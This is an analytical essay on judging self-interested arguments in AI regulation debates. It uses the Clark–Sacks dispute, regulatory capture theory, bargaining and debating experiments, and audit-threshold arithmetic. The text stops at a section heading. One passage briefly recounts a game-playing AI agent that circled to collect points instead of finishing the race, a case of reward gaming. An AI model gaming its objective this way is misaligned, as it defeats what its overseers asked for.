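# Motivated reasoning and bad faith in AI safety policy debates: how to evaluate arguments from interested parties

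## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Legislatures in the United States and elsewhere are deciding how to regulate artificial intelligence, and almost everyone who advises them stands to gain or lose from the result. AI companies, investors, chipmakers, advocacy groups, researchers and officials supply most of the arguments about how dangerous AI is and what a given law would cost. Listeners often suspect them of motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards the conclusion one wants, or of bad faith, which means giving reasons one does not believe. The suspicion is sometimes right, but legislators and voters still have to judge how good the argument itself is.

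### Clark and Sacks, October 2025

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark published a speech in his newsletter. Clark, a former technology journalist, is a co-founder of Anthropic and was then its head of policy. Anthropic is a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) described himself as "deeply afraid". He expected AI systems to keep improving fast as companies spent more on training them, and he thought nobody fully understood the results. His evidence included the safety report for Anthropic's newest model, which showed a jump in signs of situational awareness. The model sometimes behaved as though it knew it was a tool. Clark mostly asked for disclosure. He wrote that the public should force AI companies to share data on jobs, users' mental health and misaligned systems, meaning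 systems whose goals differ from the ones people want them to have.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, answered the next day on the social network X. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quoted him as saying that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem."

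Clark found this "perplexing". He told Bloomberg that his company agreed with the administration in many areas and, where it differed, put its view in a "substantive, fact-forward way". An article in The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, traced the quarrel to SB 53, a Californian law that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed a few weeks earlier. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and protects employees who report problems. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it publicly before it passed.

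Clark has an obvious stake. A week after the exchange, Anthropic's chief executive published a longer reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), which put the company's annualised revenue at $7 billion, up from $1 billion nine months before. In December an Anthropic executive told a Senate subcommittee that it had become the fourth-most valuable private company in the world (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Fear of AI can be good for such a business. Many of the industry's critics think that talk of danger makes AI companies look more powerful and more valuable, as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* observed. Costly rules can also keep out poorer rivals. Mark Zuckerberg admitted this about Facebook in 2018, when he said that complying with more rules is something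 "a larger company like ours inherently just has the resources to go do" (quoted in Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!*, 2026).

Sacks also had a financial stake. According to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI while he advised the president. Investors in young technology companies benefit when those companies face few rules. But Sacks had sold some of the holdings that posed his largest conflicts of interest. In June, Axios (2025) reported on a White House memo that covered his divestment from companies such as xAI and Meta, and he said the job had cost him a lot of money.

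So both men had a stake in the argument, and knowing only that gives a reader no way to choose between them. It is more useful to check whether state regulation of the kind Anthropic supported damages start-ups. SB 53 exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. This is strong evidence against the charge as far as SB 53 goes, and it would be just as strong if Sacks had pointed it out.

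The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the wave of state AI laws looks much too strong. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, according to a trade group's count cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and Michigan Public described most state AI laws as dealing with deepfakes or disclosure. Anthropic's support for one Californian bill cannot explain much of that. Anthropic also opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium that would have blocked all such laws, but so did 99 of 100 senators when it came to a vote.

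The word "strategy" is harder to test because it concerns what Anthropic's leaders were thinking. In December 2016, when Clark and Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they published a post about an AI agent they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The agent never finished the race. It drove in circles, hitting the same targets and catching fire, because it earned more points that way. Clark still uses the boat to explain what worries him. He held some version of this worry years before Anthropic existed to profit from it, so he is unlikely to have made it up entirely. The date of the post is not evidence that the worry is correct.

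### Three questions

The charge can be split into three questions: whether a claim is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whom it serves. To judge whether it is true, one looks at the world or the text of the bill. To judge whether the speaker believes it, one looks at their record, including what they said in private or before they had a stake. Whom it serves depends on money, power and funding. This is usually the easiest of the three to look up, which may be why so many arguments about AI policy address only that question.

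Some invented cases show how the answers come apart.

Suppose the head of a firm that audits AI models tells a committee that outsiders catch faults that developers miss when they test their own models. She will sell more audits if the committee believes her, so her claim is self-serving. But if the records of past tests support the claim, it is also true, because her financial interest doesn't change those records.

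The founder of a nine-person start-up tells a reporter that a new bill will force her to hire a compliance officer. She read this in her investor's newsletter and has been losing sleep over it. The bill covers only companies with revenue above $500 million. Her claim is false, but she believes it, so it would also be wrong to call her a liar.

A lobbyist for a large developer warns senators that a licensing agency would need at least eighteen months to approve each model. He privately expects approval to take three months and chose the larger number to frighten them. Once the agency opens, each approval takes nineteen months, so his claim was true even though he made it insincerely. A senator who had discovered his insincerity and concluded that approvals would be quick would have voted based on a false belief.

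404 Media ran into the same difficulty with the real dispute. It granted that incumbents can shape AI regulation to their advantage, and added that the argument would be far more compelling from someone other than Sacks or Elon Musk. That is reasonable advice about how much to trust Sacks's unsupported claims, but it has no bearing on whether a particular rule protects Anthropic from competition.

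### Interested parties, conflicts, motives and bad faith

An *interested party* is a person or organisation that gains or loses money, power or standing depending on which policy wins. The term carries no accusation. It applies equally to a company with a product to sell, an advocacy group whose donations rise with public alarm, and a professor whose next grant depends on the problem staying urgent.

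A *conflict of interest* is narrower. It arises when someone who owes others an impartial judgement also stands to gain from judging a particular way. Clark was an interested party, but he spoke openly for a company and nobody expected him to be impartial. Sacks held a White House post and owed the public impartial judgement, so his investments raised a question of conflict that Clark's did not. He held ethics waivers, documents that justify letting an official keep such holdings. A government-ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis told NPR the waivers were a "sham"; Sacks replied that the Office of Government Ethics had approved them and had found no conflicts among his firm's investments. Newser's *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up* (2026) reported that he left that post in March 2026 to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers.

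*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning steered, usually without the reasoner noticing, towards a conclusion they want to reach. The reasoner sincerely believes what they end up saying.

*Bad faith* means presenting an argument as one's reason while not believing it, or while knowing that one would hold the same position even if somebody answered it. The lobbyist who cited eighteen months did not believe his figure. He would also be acting in bad faith if he believed the figure but knew that the delay wasn't his reason. For example, he might say that he opposes licensing because the delay would hurt small firms, while knowing that he would still oppose the bill if the senators exempted those firms.

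Sacks's post reads most naturally as a charge of bad faith, since "fear-mongering" suggests that the fear is feigned. But a company can also build a strategy on what its people believe, so evidence of a strategy, such as lobbying records and meetings with legislators, would not by itself show that anyone lied.

### What counts as regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* is the term in the dispute that people stretch the most. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define it in two parts, and a case has to meet both:

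1. a policy outcome goes against the public interest, and
2. that outcome results from influence that industry exerted on policymakers through particular mechanisms, such as lobbying or hiring former officials.

The standard historical example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, meets both conditions. It regulated American airlines for 40 years and, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), never approved a new airline for the main routes (a "trunk carrier") in that time. The board listened to the established airlines, and passengers had fewer airlines to choose from.

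If companies lobby for a rule that makes the public better off, Wei and colleagues do not count it as capture. They regard some industry participation as desirable because companies know things that regulators need to know. If a legislature writes a bad rule without any help from industry, that is an ordinary policy failure rather than capture, even when some company profits from it. So a benefit to a firm cannot by itself establish capture. For example, a law that requires outside audits is good for auditors, but it may also prevent accidents that would have cost the public far more than the auditors' fees.

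Under the first part of the definition, a policy counts as captured only if it harms the public. Anyone who alleges regulatory capture must therefore show the harm first, and can't use the allegation as evidence of it. People also disagree about what the public interest is, and Wei and colleagues concede that the goals of AI regulation are contested and sometimes in conflict.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a looser definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, under which capture is the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. By that standard almost all successful lobbying is capture, so the word no longer implies wrongdoing. Sacks's usage is close to the oldest model, set out by the economist George Stigler in 1971, in which established firms support strict rules to keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues include that model but also cover the reverse,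 where companies lobby for rules that are too weak or for none at all. The campaign against state AI laws is therefore open to the same charge as the campaign for them, and in each case the accuser has to prove both parts.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulatory capture does not require corruption. An official who can get the technical advice she needs only from the companies she regulates may sincerely come to share their view.

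### Who is arguing, and over which rules

Frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google want rules they can work under, and may also want ones that are too burdensome for their rivals. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, have the most to fear from rules that assume the developer keeps control of the model. Start-ups and the venture capital firms that invest in them, such as Andreessen Horowitz, want low compliance costs. Chipmakers, especially Nvidia, want to sell processors to as many countries as possible. Trade associations such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represent many technology companies.

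Advocacy groups, such as those that campaign on privacy or catastrophic risk, depend on donors and public attention. Researchers and evaluators depend on grants and on access to the companies' models. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, would gain work from mandatory audits. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprinted a post in which Sacks disputed METR's independence from Anthropic. Officials have jurisdictions to defend. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reported that in November 2026 the National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states their authority over AI. Professions that AI may disrupt, including lawyers, teachers and doctors, could also press for rules of their own.

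These groups often use the word "regulation" to mean different rules. When Sacks repeated the capture charge in August 2026, Amodei answered that whether regulation entrenches large companies "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). He has a point, since the rules differ a good deal in whom they burden.

**Transparency duties** require a developer to publish information such as its safety protocols or reports of serious incidents. SB 53 mainly imposes such duties. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a similar bill, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

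**Audits** go further by having an outsider check the developer's claims. Townhall objects that an audit is a fixed cost that large companies can afford but start-ups cannot. This objection is sound if the law covers every company, but much weaker if small companies are exempt.

**Licensing** requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. Sacks calls this a "DMV for AI", after the American state offices that license drivers, and predicts long queues and an advantage for China. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food-safety rules. His example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so it is a poor guide to how licensing would affect an industry with a handful of leading firms.

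**Liability** makes a company pay for the harm its products cause after that harm happens, so the cost grows with the damage. No agency has to approve anything in advance. Amodei's essay calls for audits but doesn't mention liability, which Townhall takes as a sign that Anthropic would find liability expensive.

**Preemption** means that a national law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for months for an executive order against state AI laws, and President Trump signed one in December 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident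 reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a revision that one of the bill's sponsors outlined in November, which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. CCIA wants one national standard and warns that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections.

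**Export controls** restrict the sale of advanced chips to countries such as China. They cost Nvidia sales but cost Anthropic much less, because Anthropic buys chips and competes with Chinese developers who want the same ones. Amodei has argued that selling those chips to China endangers America's lead far more than any state law does. Anthropic has also given up revenue by refusing to sell its services to firms under Chinese control. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties were pressing for stricter controls in the annual defence bill that month.

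## How having a stake changes what people believe and say

A person with a stake may lie. They may also say only true things but leave out facts that hurt their case, or talk themselves into a view that suits them. Or they may have held the view all along and have their job because of it. All four produce much the same testimony, and only lying requires the speaker to say something they think is false.

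### Four routes from interest to argument

Suppose an AI company's head of policy tells a state senate committee that a bill requiring outside audits would delay the company's next model by a year.

If he is deliberately deceiving the committee, he has seen an internal estimate of six weeks and says a year to frighten its members. The evidence would be a document that contradicts his testimony, such as a planning schedule or an email. Committees seldom see such documents unless a court or an employee releases them.

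Selective presentation is harder to catch. Say outsiders have audited three of the company's earlier models. One audit took a year and the other two took a month each, but he mentions only the slow one. A fact-checker would find no false statements. A listener would notice the omission only if they knew about the quick audits, and the people most likely to know about them are company employees. He may even think the slow audit is the right comparison, because that model was the largest.

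Suppose an employee has sincerely persuaded himself. When he took the job, he believed that audits took a few weeks. He has since spent two years collecting reasons why they take longer, and now he expects a year. His private emails match his testimony. An outsider could observe only that his view moved towards his employer's interest after he joined. He would say that he changed his mind because he learned how audits work, which might be true.

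With selection, his view never changed. He wrote blog posts against audits as a student, and the company hired him after reading them. Selection also affects whole teams. If 30 out of 100 equally qualified people think audits are slow, and the company recruits its entire policy staff from those 30, a reporter who interviews the staff will find that they all sincerely agree. She could easily conclude that the people who know the business best agree, unless she also interviews the other 70.

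The routes also combine in one person. Jack Clark's worry is older than Anthropic, which fits selection better than self-persuasion. But since co-founding the company, he could still have persuaded himself, for example, that it is the right one to trust with the problem.

### Why motivated arguments tend to be plausible

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed a large body of psychological research and proposed that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it in a way that "would persuade a dispassionate observer". If they can't, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion.

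Kunda argues that the bias enters through the search for that justification. Someone who wants to believe she will do well at university remembers her good marks more readily than her bad ones, and may invent a theory about why her personality suits academic work. Each memory can be accurate and the theory can be reasonable. But she doesn't notice that she has consulted only part of what she knows, or that with a different wish she could have used other parts to justify the opposite belief. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this.

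Kunda distinguishes the wish for a particular answer from the wish for an accurate one. When people have no preferred answer and expect to have to justify their judgement to others, they tend to think harder and make fewer hasty errors. In the studies she reviews, though, telling people that they would have to defend their view made no difference if they had already read the material.

If Kunda is right, self-serving arguments about AI policy are likely to be fairly good, because weak ones mostly fail to convince even the people who would benefit from them. Motivated reasoning should also be easier where the evidence is thin. A company can much more easily persuade itself that a bill will slow innovation, which nobody can look up, than that the bill applies to firms with $10 million in revenue when the text says $500 million.

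### The motorcycle lawsuit

Kunda's review describes a mechanism, but it takes an experiment to show that a stake causes the bias. In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and several colleagues ran a series of experiments based on one lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. They gave the same 27 pages of evidence to a judge, who awarded $30,560, and to pairs of students, one playing the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award and said what settlement would be fair. Accurate guesses earned money or marks, so students had nothing to gain by exaggerating them. Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle, with legal fees added every five minutes.

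*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) ran the case with 98 MBA students. In the 26 pairs who negotiated without special instructions, the plaintiff's guess averaged $21,783 more than the defendant's, although both had read the same pages. Thirty-five per cent of these pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, the experimenters first asked each student to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap fell to $4,676, which is small enough to be due to chance, and only one pair failed to settle.

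That is a large effect for such a simple exercise, though 49 pairs is a small sample. In the team's earlier work, just telling people about the bias had no effect. Participants expected their opponent to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

An earlier experiment by the same three and Colin Camerer, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), varied when people learned their role. Some knew whether they were plaintiff or defendant before they read the case file, while others read it and made their guesses first. Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), explain why the order matters. In previous versions, pairs with more biased guesses settled less often, but perhaps those pairs just contained more difficult people. Because the experimenters chose who learned their role first, difficult people should turn up about equally in both groups.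 The team concluded that the bias itself causes negotiations to fail. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) traces the bias to selective evaluation of information, which fits Kunda's account well and suggests that a stake is most concerning while someone is reading the evidence.

The team also studied pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. They asked each side which other districts were comparable to its own, and again found self-serving judgements. This study is closer than the laboratory work to policy debate, where one side compares an AI bill to the most burdensome regulation it can think of and the other side picks a mild one. But it is also much harder to interpret. As Autor points out, the negotiators may have been making strategic statements, and some third factor may explain the pattern. A union official who names only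 well-paid districts could be bluffing or could believe that those are the right ones, and would give the same survey answer either way.

### Debaters who argued themselves into it

Students role-playing lawsuits might be unusually easy to sway. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) instead studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The 19 motions included the regulation of big technology companies. The organisers randomly assigned each debater to a side and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. The researchers then surveyed the debaters just before they spoke and again after the debate, which lasted about an hour.

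They measured three things. The first was debaters' belief in a factual statement that would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement in the EU, for example, debaters gave the probability that more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. The second was debaters' confidence that teams arguing for the motion would win in the other rooms, so that pride in their own skill would not affect the answer. The third was how debaters divided a donation between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

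| Difference between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (percentage points) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence, all four competitions (percentage points) | 5.9 | not measured |
| Confidence, two online competitions (percentage points) | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Donations (steps on a nine-step scale) | 0.1, not significant | 0.2 |

At the start of the competition the two groups held the same factual beliefs on average, so the gap opened after they learned which side they were on. Hearing the other side's best arguments for an hour did not close it, and the changes between the two columns are all small enough to be noise. The debaters did listen, since in the online competitions they could name 25 per cent more arguments for the opposing side afterwards than before.

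Schwardmann and colleagues tested whether debaters were only pretending to believe their side by paying them for accuracy. A correct answer improved a debater's chance of winning a prize, which was €5 for some questions and €50 for others. The higher prize did not shrink the gap in factual beliefs, which was 7.5 points at €5 and 8.1 at €50. The gap in confidence fell from about 9 points to 5, but the data are too noisy to tell whether the larger prize caused the drop. When the prize was €50, debaters lost about €2 a question on average by leaning towards their own side, which fits sincere belief better than pretence.

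The shift is modest, since a gap of 7.2 points means that each side moved by less than four. Averaged over the three measures, the effect was about 21 per cent of the average in seven laboratory studies that the researchers compiled. Part of the difference may come from journals preferring large effects, or from experimenters choosing topics that leave a lot of room for bias. One of the seven is the 1995 lawsuit experiment, which found effects of about one standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary anyway). *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated that experiment and found effects about half as large. So it would be a mistake to apply the laboratory numbers directly to lobbyists. However, the debaters had only 15 minutes with their side, and nobody has tested the effect of having a side for 15 years, as a lobbyist may. Most of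 the debaters' shift in factual beliefs was still there the next day, after they had argued about other things.

More experienced debaters shifted about half as much in their factual beliefs, but just as much in their confidence. Other professions seem to have similar biases. Stark and Milyavsky, in a study of 468 law students, cite earlier research finding that lawyers who represent a client tend, on average, to be overconfident and to judge fairness in self-serving ways. *More Than a Feelin'*, a law-journal article on settlement decisions, cites a finding that psychological experts give higher risk scores on the same facts when they think the prosecution has hired them. The same bias could affect auditors whom AI companies choose and pay.

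The competitions also offer a little evidence about selection, because debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side got higher scores from the judges. An organisation that promotes whoever argues its case best will therefore tend to promote people who believe it, even if nobody asks what they believe.

### Different starting points can look like bias

A serious objection to much of the research on motivated reasoning is that people who start with different beliefs will interpret the same evidence differently even if none of them wants a particular answer.

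Suppose two legislative aides, neither with a stake, read a study reporting that an audit law would close many small AI firms. Beforehand, the first aide thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the law would do this, and the second thought 20 per cent. They agree that half of such studies are sound and that a sound study gets the right answer. They also agree that an unsound study reports closures half the time whatever the truth is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that this study is sound:

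- first aide: (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 ÷ 0.65, or about 62 per cent
- second aide: (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 ÷ 0.35, or about 29 per cent

The second aide now says the study is probably junk. He has done the arithmetic correctly, though he looks exactly like someone who dismisses research he finds inconvenient. His confidence in the study's conclusion has risen from 20 per cent to 43, while the first aide's has risen from 80 to 92.

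Psychologists raised a version of this objection in the 1970s, and Kunda wrote partly to answer it. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, apply it to two standard experiments. In one, researchers describe the same study to everybody but tell some people that it reached a conclusion their party likes and others that it reached one their party dislikes. In the other, they keep the information the same and change which party endorses it. Both designs change more than what people want to believe. People often already had grounds to doubt the unwelcome conclusion, and they already trusted the other party less. A difference in their answers could come from those doubts, that lower trust or what they want to believe.

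The same three authors raise similar doubts in *Bayesian or biased* (2020) about experiments suggesting that clever partisans are the most biased. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) concludes that research as a whole does not justify calling partisan motivated reasoning pervasive or inevitable. That is a good reason to be careful with the phrase, since dismissing a study does not by itself show that an opponent is reasoning badly.

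Merola's *What Shapes Political Information Processing* reports that scholars now mostly agree that a test of motivated reasoning has to manipulate the motivation itself. He thinks research on partisanship has yet to do this cleanly. Doing so is difficult because researchers cannot randomly assign people to a political party. The lawsuit and debating experiments do assign the stake at random. Future plaintiffs and defendants have the same beliefs on average before they learn their roles, so differences in their initial beliefs cannot explain why their beliefs later differ.

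Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters put more effort into arguments for their own side, and that this explains part of the shift in their beliefs. It remains unclear whether the debaters wanted the facts to be on their side or simply forgot to allow for their one-sided preparation. The difference hardly matters to someone listening to a lobbyist, because lobbyists also prepare one-sidedly and their beliefs would drift towards the client's position either way.

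### Reputation works like money

The debaters wanted to win, and winning brought status among people they knew, but they had no financial stake in which side was right. The evidence for self-persuasion therefore applies at least as directly to reputational stakes as to financial ones.

A researcher might be known for forecasting a 40 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2035. Newspapers call her because of that number. When an AI system misbehaves in a test, she sees the first sign of what she predicted, and when a year passes quietly, she can say the danger is building out of sight. An unbiased person who had started at 40 per cent might well agree with both readings. She also benefits from selection, because conference organisers invite her rather than a researcher who said 3 per cent and wasn't sure.

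The columnist who wrote a book arguing that AI is hype is in the same position as the researcher. He looks for a flaw in every impressive new result and usually finds one, since most results have flaws. If he looked as hard at the disappointing results, he would find flaws there too. Like the researcher, he would lose something by writing that he had been wrong, so he has a stake even though he owns no shares in an AI company.

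An employee who does hold shares has both kinds of stake. Say she tests models for dangerous behaviour and will be rich if her company goes public next year. She thinks the testing is adequate. She may have persuaded herself of this, because otherwise she would have to accept that she has spent four years helping to build something unsafe. Selection can work through who leaves as well as who gets hired, so colleagues who thought the testing was inadequate may have resigned, leaving a team that honestly agrees with her.

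Scientific training doesn't prevent motivated reasoning. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning*, Dan Kahan, who studies how people form beliefs about risk, says that expert scientists at least sometimes evaluate evidence in ways that favour exciting conclusions they want confirmed. He adds that readers who see this only in people they disagree with are probably doing it themselves.

### What sincerity is worth

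The experiments suggest that a speaker's sincerity, which listeners work hard to judge, is little evidence that the speaker is right. In the debating experiments, debaters on both sides backed their answers with money, yet on average they leaned in opposite directions about statements that were either true or false. A listener who knew only that a debater was sincere could not have worked out which side was closer to the truth.

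Sincerity still matters, because it rules out deliberate deception. If the senators are convinced that the head of policy believes what he says about the year's delay, they can stop suspecting that he is hiding a six-week estimate. They would still not know about the two audits that took a month, how he came to his view, or why the company hired him. They would learn more by asking him for the dates of every audit the company has been through than by trying to judge his sincerity.

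## Working out who gains and who loses from a rule

The first step in evaluating witnesses' arguments at a hearing is to work out what each witness stands to gain. A legislative aide can do this before the hearing, mostly from the text of the bill and some public records.

### The procedure

1. Name the exact rule. Nobody can list the winners and losers from "AI regulation", but anyone can make a start on an annual outside audit of every developer with revenue above $500 million.
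2. List who pays, including those who pay indirectly, such as a hospital that has to wait longer for a new model.
3. List who is exempt.
4. List who gains an advantage over a rival. A company that pays can still come out ahead if its competitors pay more.
5. Write down what each party would say about the rule if it cared only about these gains and losses.

The fifth step works best if the aide does it before reading any testimony, because afterwards it is easy to find an interest that explains whatever somebody said. If a large developer supports the audit, she can say it wants to burden its rivals, and if it opposes the audit, she can say it wants to save money. Since she could have explained either position this way, she hasn't learned why the company took the one it did. For many parties she will have to write "could go either way".

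The list should also include effects other than the cost of complying, such as changes in liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes letting developers opt in to certification by a private body in exchange for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A developer might happily pay the certification fees to avoid being sued, so an aide who counted only the fees might wrongly expect developers to object. The losers would be people harmed by customers' misuse of the models.

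A company might care much more about how investors react to a rule than about what the rule costs. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion and Anthropic one of up to $1.5 trillion. At the top valuation for OpenAI, a rule that moved the company's value by 1 per cent would change it by $14 billion, enough to pay for 7,000 audits at $2 million each.

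Rules can affect the grants, careers and reputations of officials and researchers. A think-tank expert told Wei and colleagues that whoever writes the first AI rules will be "highly sought after" by industry. A congressional staffer who writes those rules would gain if they were so complicated that companies needed her to explain them, and would lose if her next employer resented them.

| Party | Interests in stricter rules | Interests in looser rules |
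|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Burdens on rivals, legal certainty, protection from lawsuits, a reputation for responsibility | Lower costs, faster releases, fewer disclosures, less liability |
| Open-weight developers | Rules that bind only the largest closed developers | No duty to control a model after publishing it |
| Chipmakers | Public trust that keeps new data centres welcome | More customers at home and abroad |
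| Venture investors | Burdens on companies they do not own | Lower costs for the companies they do own, and higher prices when they sell them |
| Start-ups | Costs that fall only on larger rivals, or a market for their own safety products | No fixed costs, now or after they grow |
| Safety organisations and their donors | Influence, grants, vindication; for some donors, an advantage for a company they part-own | Good relations with companies that give them access; for some donors, the value of their AI shares |
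| Academic critics | Grants for independent research, credit for having warned early | Company funding and computing power; for those who call AI overrated, their reputation |
| Officials | Larger budgets, wider powers, credit for acting | Campaign donations, local investment, later jobs in industry |

Parties in the same row often disagree. OpenAI wants only federal regulation, while Anthropic supports state laws such as those of New York and California, as the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported. A party can also belong in more than one row. Andreessen Horowitz had billions of dollars in AI start-ups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), but it owns a large stake in OpenAI too. Its arguments on behalf of small companies may therefore also help one of the largest.

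### Why a company might want to be regulated

In his 1971 theory of capture, George Stigler argued that industries often seek out regulation, and that regulators then mostly run it for the industry's benefit. A government can subsidise companies, keep newcomers out, hold back substitute products and fix prices, which they can't do for themselves. Each firm gains enough to pay for a lobbyist. Customers lose more in total, but each loses too little to bother finding out about it.

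Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks took their freight, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. He found that limits tended to be higher where farmers had more trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances and faced less competition from trucks. This pattern is consistent with interest groups influencing the limits, though we can't tell from it what any legislator was thinking.

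Stigler's theory leaves out supporters who have nothing to sell. The economist Bruce Yandle added them in 1983 with a story about laws that ban alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists support the ban because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it closes the legal shops for a day. Even if the two groups never meet, the Baptists give politicians a reason they can repeat in public, and the bootleggers can quietly contribute money.

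In AI policy, someone who fears a catastrophe and a developer that can easily afford audits may both back an audit bill. Similarly, a lawyer who sincerely thinks that only Congress should regulate national markets may join the campaign against state AI laws, as may an investor who wants his start-ups left alone.

Identifying the bootleggers suggests which details of a bill to check, because they and the Baptists want different versions of it, though it does not settle whether the Baptists are right about alcohol. Only the Baptists would want the police to arrest bootleggers on Sundays. Likewise, an advocate worried about catastrophe would want independent auditors to have full access to the most dangerous models. A developer that only wanted an advantage would prefer an audit it can pass without changing anything, and would want its small rivals to need one too.

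### A $2 million audit

Suppose a law makes every AI developer pay for an outside audit costing $2 million a year. As a share of annual revenue, the audit costs:

- 10 per cent for a firm earning $20 million
- 0.4 per cent for a firm earning $500 million
- about 0.003 per cent for a firm earning $65 billion

The smallest firm's burden is 3,250 times the largest firm's. Stigler's theory predicts that the largest firm would support this law, since it would barely notice the cost and some of its future competitors might close.

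The first American law to require such audits is Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer needs an annual audit if it trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California and New York use the same revenue threshold in their laws.

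With that threshold, the firm earning $20 million pays nothing and the giant still pays its $2 million, so the law very slightly favours the small firm. The giant keeps a small advantage over a challenger just above the threshold, which pays about 0.4 per cent of its revenue, but that cost is unlikely to drive the challenger out of business.

The answer could change if Illinois lowered the threshold to $10 million, because the small firm would pay 10 per cent again. Even if the threshold stays the same, a start-up may grow past it or lose its exemption when a large company buys it.

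The computing threshold will also cover more models as training gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that such thresholds eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. This is a good objection to a law that uses a computing threshold alone, but a weaker one to SB 315's audits, which apply only to developers that also meet the revenue test. A small firm that trains a very large model would still face some of the law's lighter duties.

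The $2 million is an invented figure, and nobody yet knows the real one. The audit provisions don't take effect until January 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. An audit could also take up engineers' time or delay a release, which may cost more than the fee. But a company with dozens of models would probably pay more than a company with one, which would narrow the gap between large and small firms.

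A developer that wanted to use audits against start-ups would lobby for a low threshold or none. Anthropic says it proposed an early version of the exemption for smaller companies in California's SB 53. That counts against Stigler's explanation of Anthropic's support for the law, though not decisively, because a company might also offer an exemption to get a bill passed and hope to narrow it later.

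### What 17 interviews found

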